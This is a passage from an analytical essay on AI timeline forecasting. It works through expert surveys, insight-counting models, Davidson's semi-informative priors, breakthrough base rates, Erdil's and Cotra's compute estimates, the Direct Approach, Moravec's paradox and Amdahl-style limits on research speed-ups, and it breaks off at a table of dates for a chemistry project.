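| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | 180 |
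| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz | Language | 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later calculated the median for all his answers as 372 years from 2020. This is exactly what a 5% answer from 2012 implies.

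The same page applies the same arithmetic to a larger 2016 survey and gets 36 years. The main known difference between the surveys is that Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience imply 142 years, while those of the 69 people with less than ten years' experience imply 24.

Acceleration could produce this gap even if everyone reported accurately. Suppose a field covers 1% of the distance in one decade and 9% in the next. A researcher who worked through both decades has seen 10% covered in twenty years and extrapolates that the rest will take 180 more. A colleague who arrived halfway through has seen 9 of the remaining 99 percentage points covered in ten years and extrapolates to 100 more. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress was speeding up.

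Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, had already noticed that experts' answers conflicted. When asked for a date, experts put human-level AI thirty or forty years away, but the estimates of recent progress that Hanson collected implied a much longer wait. Grace suggested that his small sample might have come from slow subfields or from researchers who were hard to impress.

The veterans were much too pessimistic, at least about language. Cardie's 20% was the highest estimate from anyone who thought the field still had some distance to go, and it implied a date of about 2093. Ten years after she gave it, GPT-4 could translate and summarise about as well as many people. Anyone who estimates how far a field has come is implicitly counting the ideas still missing and assuming that each will move the field about equally far. That assumption was badly wrong for language, where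 one network design from 2017, the transformer, moved the field a very long way once people trained it with enough text and computing power.

### Counting past insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small research group, tried to count the ideas directly, using a list that goes back to China's Han dynasty. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's description of insights as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources, which excludes progress that comes from buying more computers.

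Epoch AI's review of forecasting models explains how this one turns a list of discoveries into dates. The model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM (a 1997 design that helped neural networks remember earlier parts of a sequence), fits a straight line to the running total since 1945 and extends the line. The user then guesses what share of the necessary insights people already have, or uses a Pareto distribution to estimate it. Under a Pareto distribution, if people have found n insights and still aren't finished, the chance that they need more than m in total is (n/m)^α. The smaller α is, the more likely a very large total becomes.

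The estimate depends heavily on α. Suppose people have found 100 insights and find two more each year, so that they will have 150 in 25 years. The chance that 150 are enough is 1 − 100/150, or 33%, if α = 1, but 8% if α = 0.2. The list supplies the 100 and the two per year, but it contains almost no information about α.

One advantage of the method is that if a historian splits every insight into two, the totals become 200 and 300 but the answer stays the same. This works only if the historian splits old and recent insights equally, though, and recent work is easier to split because people remember it in more detail.

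Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. When Epoch AI's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave this one 3% on average. They thought the straight line could overestimate progress, because researchers may have found the easy insights first, or underestimate it, because growing investment may speed up discovery.

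### Davidson's semi-informative priors

We can forecast without a list of missing ideas. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and heard once a year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson asks what that person should have believed in 2021 about when AGI would arrive.

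Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might have produced AGI. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial, so it represents how easy AGI seemed before anybody had tried. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes". The larger v is, the more slowly failures lower the starting estimate. Davidson prefers a value of 1.

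Laplace's rule of succession is the classic version of this calculation, with N set at 2 and v at 1. After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. Davidson rejects this estimate because the rule also implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and an estimate that starts that high will still be too high after 64 failures.

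To choose a better N, he looks at 11 comparable projects, all ambitious technologies that scientists explicitly set out to develop. They took a median of 75 years. He also considers how rarely any technology changes work as much as AGI would, which suggests a lower probability. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, and says that all the arguments for it are fairly weak. With 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 4%.

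If a trial is a fixed increase in computing power instead of a year, the 4% becomes 15%, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly enough for many trials to occur in the period. His overall estimate, which averages over several definitions and includes some chance that AGI is impossible, is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

The method's main weakness is that it counts each year without AGI as a failure, regardless of what AI learned to do that year. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the six years since 2020 count as six more failures, and Davidson's central value with yearly trials gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the following ten years. Davidson acknowledges that his framework excludes evidence about how close AGI is, and that some people consider this the most important evidence available. He meant the result as a starting point to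 adjust.

He also tested what happens if AGI requires several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of AGI is much lower at first, but after a few decades it is within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model, because someone who doesn't know how many steps there are can't rule out that only one remains. So knowing that several ideas are needed, but not how many, changes his forecast surprisingly little.

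### Breakthroughs per decade

In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners' in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. In the recommendations themselves, Anthropic said only that such systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published that November, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Existing trends were much too slow, so he thought it would probably take a breakthrough that made AI progress much faster. He estimated that breakthroughs of that size arrive "more like every 10 years than every couple of years", at least for automating software engineering.

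Greenblatt's two numbers are roughly consistent. If such breakthroughs happen at random once a decade on average, there was about a 14% chance of one in the 18 months he was considering. It would also have had to come early enough and be large enough to make the difference. Ordinary advances don't count towards this rate, because Greenblatt regards them as already part of the trend.

A base rate like this can be turned into a forecast for any number of missing ideas. Suppose that automating research needs two breakthroughs, and that they follow the Poisson distribution used earlier for independent discoveries. If μ is the number expected in some period, the chance of getting at least two is 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ). At one per decade, μ for the next ten years is 1, and the chance is 26%. If extra research effort triples the rate, μ is 3, and the chance is 80%. Other numbers give very different answers:

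| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within ten years, one per decade | Chance within ten years, three per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 10 | almost zero | 0.1% |

Both inputs matter, but people can use history to argue about the rate. No comparable record exists for the number of ideas needed. Raising that number from two to five seems like a small change, but it turns a likely event into an unlikely one.

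### Why the count keeps changing

Even the historical rate depends on what counts as a breakthrough. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski counts two big changes of method at the leading companies in about four years, or five per decade, compared with Greenblatt's one. In 2022 the companies began training chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and in 2024 they began training "reasoning models" on problems whose answers a computer can check. Demski and Greenblatt may agree completely about what happened, since Greenblatt counts only breakthroughs that break the trend.

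If the estimator counts the missing ideas in the same units, the difference doesn't affect the expected share of progress, but it does affect the chance of finding all the ideas by a given date. If one of Greenblatt's breakthroughs is worth five of Demski's changes, then needing two breakthroughs means needing ten changes. Either way, the next decade should bring half of what is needed. But the chance of getting everything within ten years is 26% when counted in breakthroughs and only 3% when counted in changes, which is about eight times lower. Good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many small steps, whereas two large steps can easily both come early.

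People usually decide what counts as one idea after the fact. The transformer counts as one idea on most lists, but it combined a method called attention, which translation systems already used, with several recent tricks for training deep networks. If it had failed, nobody would list it. Deciding what counts as conceptual work in a discovery involves the same kind of judgement and is just as prone to hindsight bias.

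Failed ideas are also missing from the lists. In the 1980s, companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists wrote by hand, which many people thought were the route to machine intelligence. Someone listing the insights behind current AI has no reason to give them much space. Because these lists mostly contain ideas that worked, they can't show how many plausible ideas researchers had to try for each success.

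Sometimes a field lacks hardware or data rather than ideas. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, in 1986, but its biggest successes came after 2012. Someone wondering in 2005 why computers were so bad at recognising objects might have concluded that a concept was missing, when the field mostly lacked fast enough chips and a million labelled photographs.

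Something similar happened with language. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no amount of text would teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this the following year. One correct answer doesn't prove that the model understands how objects move, but it shows how easily an expert can count an idea as missing when more training will supply it.

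Ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, and the rate at which they do can be estimated without counting ideas. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used over 200 test results to estimate that the computing needed for a given language-modelling score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a team with four times as much computing as its rivals could, on average, do without the last 16 months of new methods. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of about 2 to 22 months. Over ten years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 33,000 if it halved every eight months, but by a factor of 44 if it halved every 22 months. The study also measures progress by how well models predict text, so it could easily miss an idea that mainly helps with something else.

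Greenblatt expected from METR's trend that 50% horizons would reach about 16 hours and 80% horizons about three hours by the end of 2026. METR measured roughly those values for Mythos Preview in March, nine months early. A forecaster counting breakthroughs couldn't tell from the horizons alone whether one had occurred, because more computing, better data and many small improvements could have had the same effect.

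### Falling returns to research effort

The 80% in the worked example is based on the assumption that extra effort tripled the rate of breakthroughs, but tripling the effort may not be enough to do that. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. Their best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors that fit on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. So progress per researcher had halved about every ten years. Across the American economy, they found that it halved about every 13 years.

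Suppose the effort needed for an AI breakthrough also doubles every decade. Tripling the effort now would then yield an expected 2.2 breakthroughs in the next ten years instead of 3, and the chance of at least two would fall from 80% to 64%. Without the extra effort, that chance would fall from 26% to 16%.

It might be more realistic to assume that difficulty rises with each discovery rather than over time, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. If the second breakthrough takes twice as much effort as the first, the chances are 60% with tripled effort and 15% without. The rising difficulty matters more when more ideas are missing, because if it doubles every time, the fifth breakthrough takes 16 times as much effort as the first.

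Bloom and his co-authors treat each doubling of transistors as the same amount of progress. If they had counted the transistors added instead, they would have found that each researcher's contribution had risen enormously. Neither measure is obviously right for AI, because nobody knows whether the next important concept is like another doubling or like a single discovery that one person might make in an afternoon. Still, if AI resembles the chip industry, research effort has to grow just to keep a constant pace, and forecasters who multiply the historical rate of discovery by the growth in researchers will tend to be too optimistic. If the yield from a given amount of effort halves every ten years, tripling effort once keeps the rate of discovery above its starting level for only about 16 years.

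### Many missing ideas, one or two, or none

Benson-Tilsen expects that many ideas are still missing. He argues that a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through an enormous search with very rich feedback, since it could test each design by how well it grew into a working mind. People have found few such ideas, and he doesn't think those few are very impressive. He considers the performance of current systems weak evidence that they contain the rest, because these systems need far more data than people do, and a person who knew everything they know could do much more with it.

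He puts particular weight on whether a mind originates its own ideas. He says a child works out the concept of a chair largely independently and then learns the word for it, while language models mostly take over concepts that people have already formed. People who are sure that AGI will arrive soon observe that AI keeps mastering new tasks and infer that truly creative work will be next. He asks what justifies that inference, though he doesn't claim that AGI soon is impossible.

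Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski puts the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%. In 2025 Demski agreed that models did poorly on novel problems. When he asked them to prove new theorems, their proofs tended to contain a hidden step that assumed the conclusion. But he didn't think these flaws were permanent. He pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models on about as much language as a child hears and reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2's writing was fluent but often incoherent, so the result shows that models can get closer to children's learning efficiency, but not that they can match it.

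Another participant in their discussion objected that Demski was playing whack-a-mole, answering each known shortcoming while others remained undiscovered. Demski accepted the comparison but thought it supported his view. He argued that a company that fails to fix a flaw in its model can try again, and that it only needs to fix enough flaws for the AI to start fixing them itself.

Later evidence has weakened Benson-Tilsen's claim about novel tasks more than any other part of his case. OpenAI's October release included many new theorems with computer-checked proofs, and a model that habitually assumes its conclusion could not have produced them. He could fairly reply that mathematicians supplied the questions and nearly all the concepts in them, but that reply concerns fewer missing abilities than his original list did.

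At an Axios event in December 2025, Demis Hassabis said that scaling up current systems might be enough for AGI, but that he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary. He has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency among the things that current systems lack. This kind of answer is probably the most useful to a forecaster, because people could notice when systems gain those abilities. But three abilities needn't correspond to one or two ideas, and as the head of a laboratory that hopes to find those ideas, he has reasons to think the remaining work is manageable.

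Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 makes most sense if no major idea is missing. Redwood Research reconstructs the reasoning as smooth progress in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. By that reasoning, AI should be able to do virtually all research engineering at Anthropic by December 2026. The forecast looks very likely to fail, because in October OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded on only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic may, however, have better systems than it has released. If the forecast fails, that would be much stronger evidence against the date than against the view that current methods are enough. Greenblatt thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, and he planned to become more confident that the current approach would produce it if 2026 went roughly as he expected.

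A forecaster who can't choose between these positions can average over them. As a rough illustration, let "none" mean zero missing breakthroughs, Hassabis's view two, and Benson-Tilsen's ten, and ignore the time that engineering would take. With equal weights and one breakthrough per decade, the chance of having every necessary idea within ten years is 42%. Tripling the rate raises it to 60%. At the original rate, giving "none" a weight of 60% and splitting the rest equally raises the chance from 42% to 65%, while giving the 60% to Benson-Tilsen's view lowers it to 25%. These weights can be very unstable. Demski reports that his median estimate of when superintelligence will arrive has been decades away when he has mostly been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and a few years away when he has been talking to people who expect it soon.

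## Estimating difficulty from computation, data and evolution

Forecasters who don't know how many ideas are still missing can estimate how much computation or data would be enough to find those ideas or do without them. For example, the human brain can do science, and people can roughly estimate how much computation it performs. Such estimates can cover tasks that no AI can yet do, but they rely on a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

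### Extrapolating from AI, or reasoning from the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, describes two ways to forecast AI. One is to extrapolate from what AI can do now and how fast it is improving, as in Hanson's survey and the time-horizon charts. The other is to start from the task and ask how much computation the brain needs for it, how much training data exists, and how hard it is to tell good attempts from bad ones. Erdil thinks extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but he prefers to reason from the task when AI can't do it at all.

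Erdil gives three examples of failed extrapolation. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over, assuming that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer's ability to write rules for every situation. Neural networks then learned many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. In the 2010s the leading systems learned to predict labels from examples, and the economics book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Chatbots and image generators soon made that description too narrow. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which Erdil points out omits programming, mathematics and image generation.

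Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024. Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (about 20%) by the share of that work worth automating (23%) and by the likely savings, and predicted that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate of the effect of slightly better language models, but he expects AI to gain abilities that current systems lack entirely.

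Forecasting AI from the brain's computing power has failed too. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Erdil's example is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029. That prediction could still come true, but it isn't a success yet.

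### Erdil's calculation

Erdil lists three things that together should be enough to build a neural network that can do any mental task people can do: the computation to run a brain, the computation and data for a lifetime of learning, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, explains where the figures for the brain come from. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation (a floating-point operation, or FLOP), the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations per second. Erdil uses 10¹⁵, about as many as one high-end AI chip can perform. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations.

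The algorithm must be fairly short, because people inherit it. Storing the strengths of 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, but the genome holds less than one gigabyte. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, though three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes.) So the genome can't specify the brain's connections, only its general design and how it learns. Erdil argues from thermodynamics that evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations of useful computation to find that design.

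Companies already have enough computation for human-level AI and, for most tasks, enough data. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in about 2023. Since human-level AI hasn't followed, Erdil concludes that the algorithms are still worse than the brain's. He assumes that the computation needed to find better algorithms lies between the total used so far and 10⁴⁵ operations, with each order of magnitude in that range equally likely. The total so far is probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations.

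The range from 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁵ spans 15 orders of magnitude. Erdil expected the total to rise about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which would cover three of the 15, so the chance of finding a good enough algorithm would be 20%. He halved this in case the model was wrong and got a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The table shows the chance before halving for other starting points and upper bounds.

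| Total spent so far | Upper bound 10⁴⁰ | Upper bound 10⁴⁵ | Upper bound 10⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 21% | 16% | 13% |
| 10²⁸ | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| 10³⁰ | 30% | 20% | 15% |

The result is fairly stable because even large changes to the endpoints barely change the length of the range. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that slower rate, the total would rise about 120-fold in five years, and the 20% would fall to 14%.

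The assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely matters more than the endpoints. Researchers can learn why an experiment failed and reuse parts of old designs, which evolution couldn't do deliberately. Someone who puts half the probability between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ for this reason gets 30% instead of 20%. Companies can also make up for a worse algorithm with more training, and Erdil expects the first human-level systems to be built this way. He thinks this should raise the estimate well above 10%, but doesn't know by how much.

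### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made a more elaborate estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used six guesses of the computation needed, called biological anchors. As Epoch AI explains, one anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, and another is the computation one person's brain performs as they grow up. A third uses the size of the genome.

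The remaining three start from the brain's processing power and use scaling laws to estimate how much training a network of similar power would need. They differ in how much experience they assume is needed to measure whether a change to the network helped. Training takes far more computation if each measurement requires a year-long project than if it requires only seconds.

Cotra averaged the anchors, weighting each by how plausible she thought it was. She then projected spending, the price of computation and improvements in algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on her report, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

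Her estimate now looks too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, uses a review by John Crox to compare her projections with Epoch AI's data. The comparison tracks "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Cotra expected the effective computation available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She predicted spending and chip prices fairly well. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which became about three times as efficient.

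Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

A simplified version of her calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose transformative AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective computation than the best model had in 2020. That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, until 2042, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, until 2032. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster. Critics who attacked the strangest anchors were therefore mostly arguing about numbers that affect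 the date less. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the extension's central date moved from 2043 to about 2030.

Models trained since 2020 have used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime without becoming transformative, so the lifetime anchor is too low for current algorithms. The retrospective also rules out the anchor based on seconds, because METR's time horizons have reached hours. That argument is weaker, because METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon measures how much experience it takes to improve the model.

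### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, which doesn't rely on biology. It estimates how much training a language model needs before an expert can't distinguish its writing from a human expert's. They argue that a model whose scientific papers pass this test must be at least as competent as the people who write real ones. The method gives an upper bound on the training needed for competence, because a model could be competent while remaining easy to distinguish from a human, as Go programs are.

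The calculation starts with a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing isn't completely predictable. The difference L − E therefore measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. The number of tokens a human judge needs is roughly

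K = s × c / (L − E)

Here c is the total evidence needed, about 1.8 for 90% confidence, and s is how many times more text a person needs than an ideal judge. Researchers choose K, such as the length of a paper, then calculate how small L − E must be and how much training that takes.

Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long and uses a median guess of 53 for s. With those values and Epoch's constants, L − E must fall to about 0.017, which takes about 10³¹ operations. Under the scaling law, training would also require about 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens of text. Since 120 million average papers contain only about 7 × 10¹¹ tokens, models would need far more text from other sources or a way to learn more from each page.

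The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses, because a model's error falls slowly as training increases. A model needs about three million times as much computation to stay undetected in a text ten times as long. Epoch's staff put s between about 10 and 290, and that range alone changes the required computation by nearly ten orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring s by timing how quickly trained readers recognise machine-written text.

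Epoch lowered the estimated requirements somewhat, because the method gives an upper bound, and added projections of spending, chips and algorithms. The January 2024 version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median date of 2029. Epoch calls this an illustration of what happens if trends continue, not its overall view.

The mathematical results of 2026 fit the view that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound. Models proved important new theorems without anyone first having to show that their writing was indistinguishable from a mathematician's. Companies had also trained models to solve problems with checkable answers, not just to imitate text. So models can become competent well before they meet the Direct Approach's standard of indistinguishability.

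A scientific paper is a weaker test of laboratory research. A model can invent the yield in a chemistry paper, and a judge who only reads the paper may not notice. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and tools, so the judge could repeat the reaction, but a scaling law for predicting text doesn't show how often the reaction would work. The average paper is also fairly routine, so matching it takes much less conceptual work than general relativity did.

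### Whether evolution left science easy to automate

These calculations don't show which tasks AI will master first. Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but couldn't match one-year-olds at seeing and moving, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had little time to make people good at abstract thought, so machines should match people at it sooner.

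Erdil adds that evolution will have optimised an old skill only if it strongly affected survival or reproduction. To judge this, he suggests looking at how far the best people outperform typical people with the same training. Natural selection tends to reduce differences in the skills that most affect survival and reproduction, so nearly everyone walks well, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. A large gap suggests that evolution hasn't optimised a skill much and that AI may master it early. On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before plumbing or surgery.

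He was right about mathematics and programming, at least so far. But *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by a critic of the idea, offers another explanation. AI may improve fastest where it can make millions of attempts and get immediate, accurate feedback, as in chess. Mathematics and programming also offer this kind of feedback, while law and much of science don't.

The essay also objects that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Measuring an image's brightness is easy for people and machines, and predicting hit songs is hard for both. Researchers pay little attention to tasks like these, and leaving them out exaggerates how opposed human and machine difficulty are. Image recognition was a standard example of a hard task for machines until about 2012, when deep learning made it much easier. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning existed before Moravec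 published his book.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for abstract work that is hard to check. In METR's November update, models did badly on the two tasks that depend on judgement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. These results favour the explanation based on feedback, but they are also consistent with Erdil's account, because he also expects AI to struggle where good training data are scarce.

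Researchers also use their hands and instruments, which complicates the estimate for science. In the October chemistry project, robots handled the chemicals in a laboratory designed for machines, so they didn't need a chemist's dexterity. Work that a laboratory can't so easily rearrange for robots, such as collecting fossils or operating on a mouse, should be harder to automate. The project needed people most to diagnose why its first round failed, a task that was partly abstract reasoning.

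Judging which questions matter is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, and the best scientists seem to be much better at it than typical ones. It should therefore be one of the easier skills to automate by Erdil's measure. This evolutionary argument suggests that good scientific judgement may not require an especially sophisticated algorithm, but it doesn't show that the data to train one exists. Shalyt and colleagues noted that models have few written examples of such judgement to learn from. It can also take years to find out whether a judgement was right.

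### What rare facts in the training data can show

Data also affect what a model can discover after training. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) connects discovery with "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea comes from a statistical method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, the survey has probably missed other species. Similarly, if many facts in a dataset appear only once, the dataset is probably missing many true facts.

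The theorem makes several assumptions:

- There is a finite set of possible statements, and each training document contains one true statement.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Some unseen statements form a "frontier", where each has a probability of being true between α and β, given the data.
- Outside the frontier, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other.
- A technical condition keeps frontier statements separate from those in the data when the model's probabilities are checked against the truth.

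Let μ be the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents, and ρ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If the dataset is large and the model's probabilities are accurate, the theorem says approximately that

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ βμ

Suppose μ is 0.4, α is 0.1, and β and ρ are both 0.5. Between 2% and 20% of the model's statements would then be discoveries. It would also make between one and nine false frontier statements for each true one. The full bounds include calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right ones. A larger error raises the upper bound and lowers the lower one.

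Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the relationship with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials test, the models received extra training on data from the November 2024 version of a database. They were then given a set of elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition hidden, and had to give the exact formula of a material that was added to the database later. A monofact in this test was a combination of elements that appeared only once in the extra training data. In the genomics test, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three cell types.

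In both tests, the models made more discoveries when a larger share of the training examples were monofacts. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the formulas when there were no monofacts, 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all of them were. The increase remained when Uzunoglu and colleagues held the number of different element combinations fixed. It disappeared when they repeated the training data three or five times, which made the models' probabilities less accurate. Models trained only on DNA discovered far fewer materials, however many monofacts the DNA data contained.

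The experiment shows that rare examples help, but the model still found about three-quarters as many formulas without any monofacts in its extra training. It had already learned from far more text before the experiment, which the monofact rate doesn't measure. The tests also supplied much of what a scientist would have to choose, including the elements and the desired properties. The theorem is similarly limited because it assumes a fixed set of possible statements. It doesn't cover discovering a concept that nobody can yet express, so it is a better guide to searching for materials than to finding a new theory of gravity.

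### What Yudkowsky and other critics object to

Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with the brain are of very little use for predicting when AI will arrive, because they assume that machines will use computation in a similar way. Before the Wright brothers, nobody could have predicted when people would fly by calculating how much energy birds use. He expected a new approach to AI to arrive before the 2050s and make Cotra's figures irrelevant.

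Cotra's defenders reply that she was setting a rough upper limit on the computation needed, so a method that needs less wouldn't contradict her. But an upper limit doesn't help much with predicting dates if AI may arrive decades earlier. The retrospective finds that Yudkowsky was probably right that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's central date. It credits Cotra with predicting how AI would be developed, since most progress has come from scaling up deep learning and no new approach has yet replaced it.

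The rate of algorithmic progress varies greatly between tasks, and no one has measured it for scientific research as a whole, so better estimates of it can't fully solve the problem that made Cotra's forecast wrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra should have used a range instead of a single value for key inputs such as this rate. The threefold yearly gain in the retrospective is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate that the computation needed halves about every eight months. If it halved every 14 months instead, the date in the simplified calculation would move from 2032 to about 2035.

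Even a perfect estimate of the computation needed wouldn't give a date for automated research. In Epoch's model, transformative AI arrives once enough effective computation is available, but someone still has to run the training, find suitable data and make the system work. By Erdil's argument, companies have had enough computation for a human lifetime of learning since about 2023, but they still haven't automated research. A forecaster can treat the Direct Approach's 57% as the chance that computation is no longer the obstacle by 2030. If they think there is a 50% chance that the other problems will also be solved by then, their forecast should be about 29%.

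## Converting task difficulty into a pace of research

A forecaster who knows which research tasks AI can do still has to work out how much faster the research will go. The gain is usually smaller than the list of tasks suggests, because the steps AI can't speed up take as long as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967, when he argued that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel.

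Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into steps AI can take over, and let k be how many times faster AI does them. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI takes over tasks that make up 70% of a project's time and does them ten times faster, the project takes 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 of its original time, a speed-up of 2.7 times. If AI did those tasks instantly, the project would still be only 3.3 times faster. To make a project ten times faster, even an infinitely fast AI would have to take over tasks that make up 90% of the original time.

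After the tenfold improvement, the steps that AI can't do take up 81% of the project's time (0.3/0.37), so shortening them helps more than making the AI faster. Doubling the AI's speed again raises the overall speed-up from 2.7 to 3.0, while halving the time people need for the other steps raises it to 4.5.

People can easily misuse the formula by counting tasks instead of time. If AI does nine of a project's ten tasks, but the tenth takes half of the project's total time, the project can't become more than twice as fast. The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another. A biologist who is waiting for cells to grow can work on another project, so a laboratory's total output may rise more than the speed of any one project. Output then depends on which resource runs out first, such as robots, money or the attention of people who can tell what went wrong.

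### A month at Molecule.one

The October chemistry project is a good test because IT之家 gives dates for most of its steps.

| Dates | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 October | Gemini and Maria propose the reaction and a detailed plan | 3 days |
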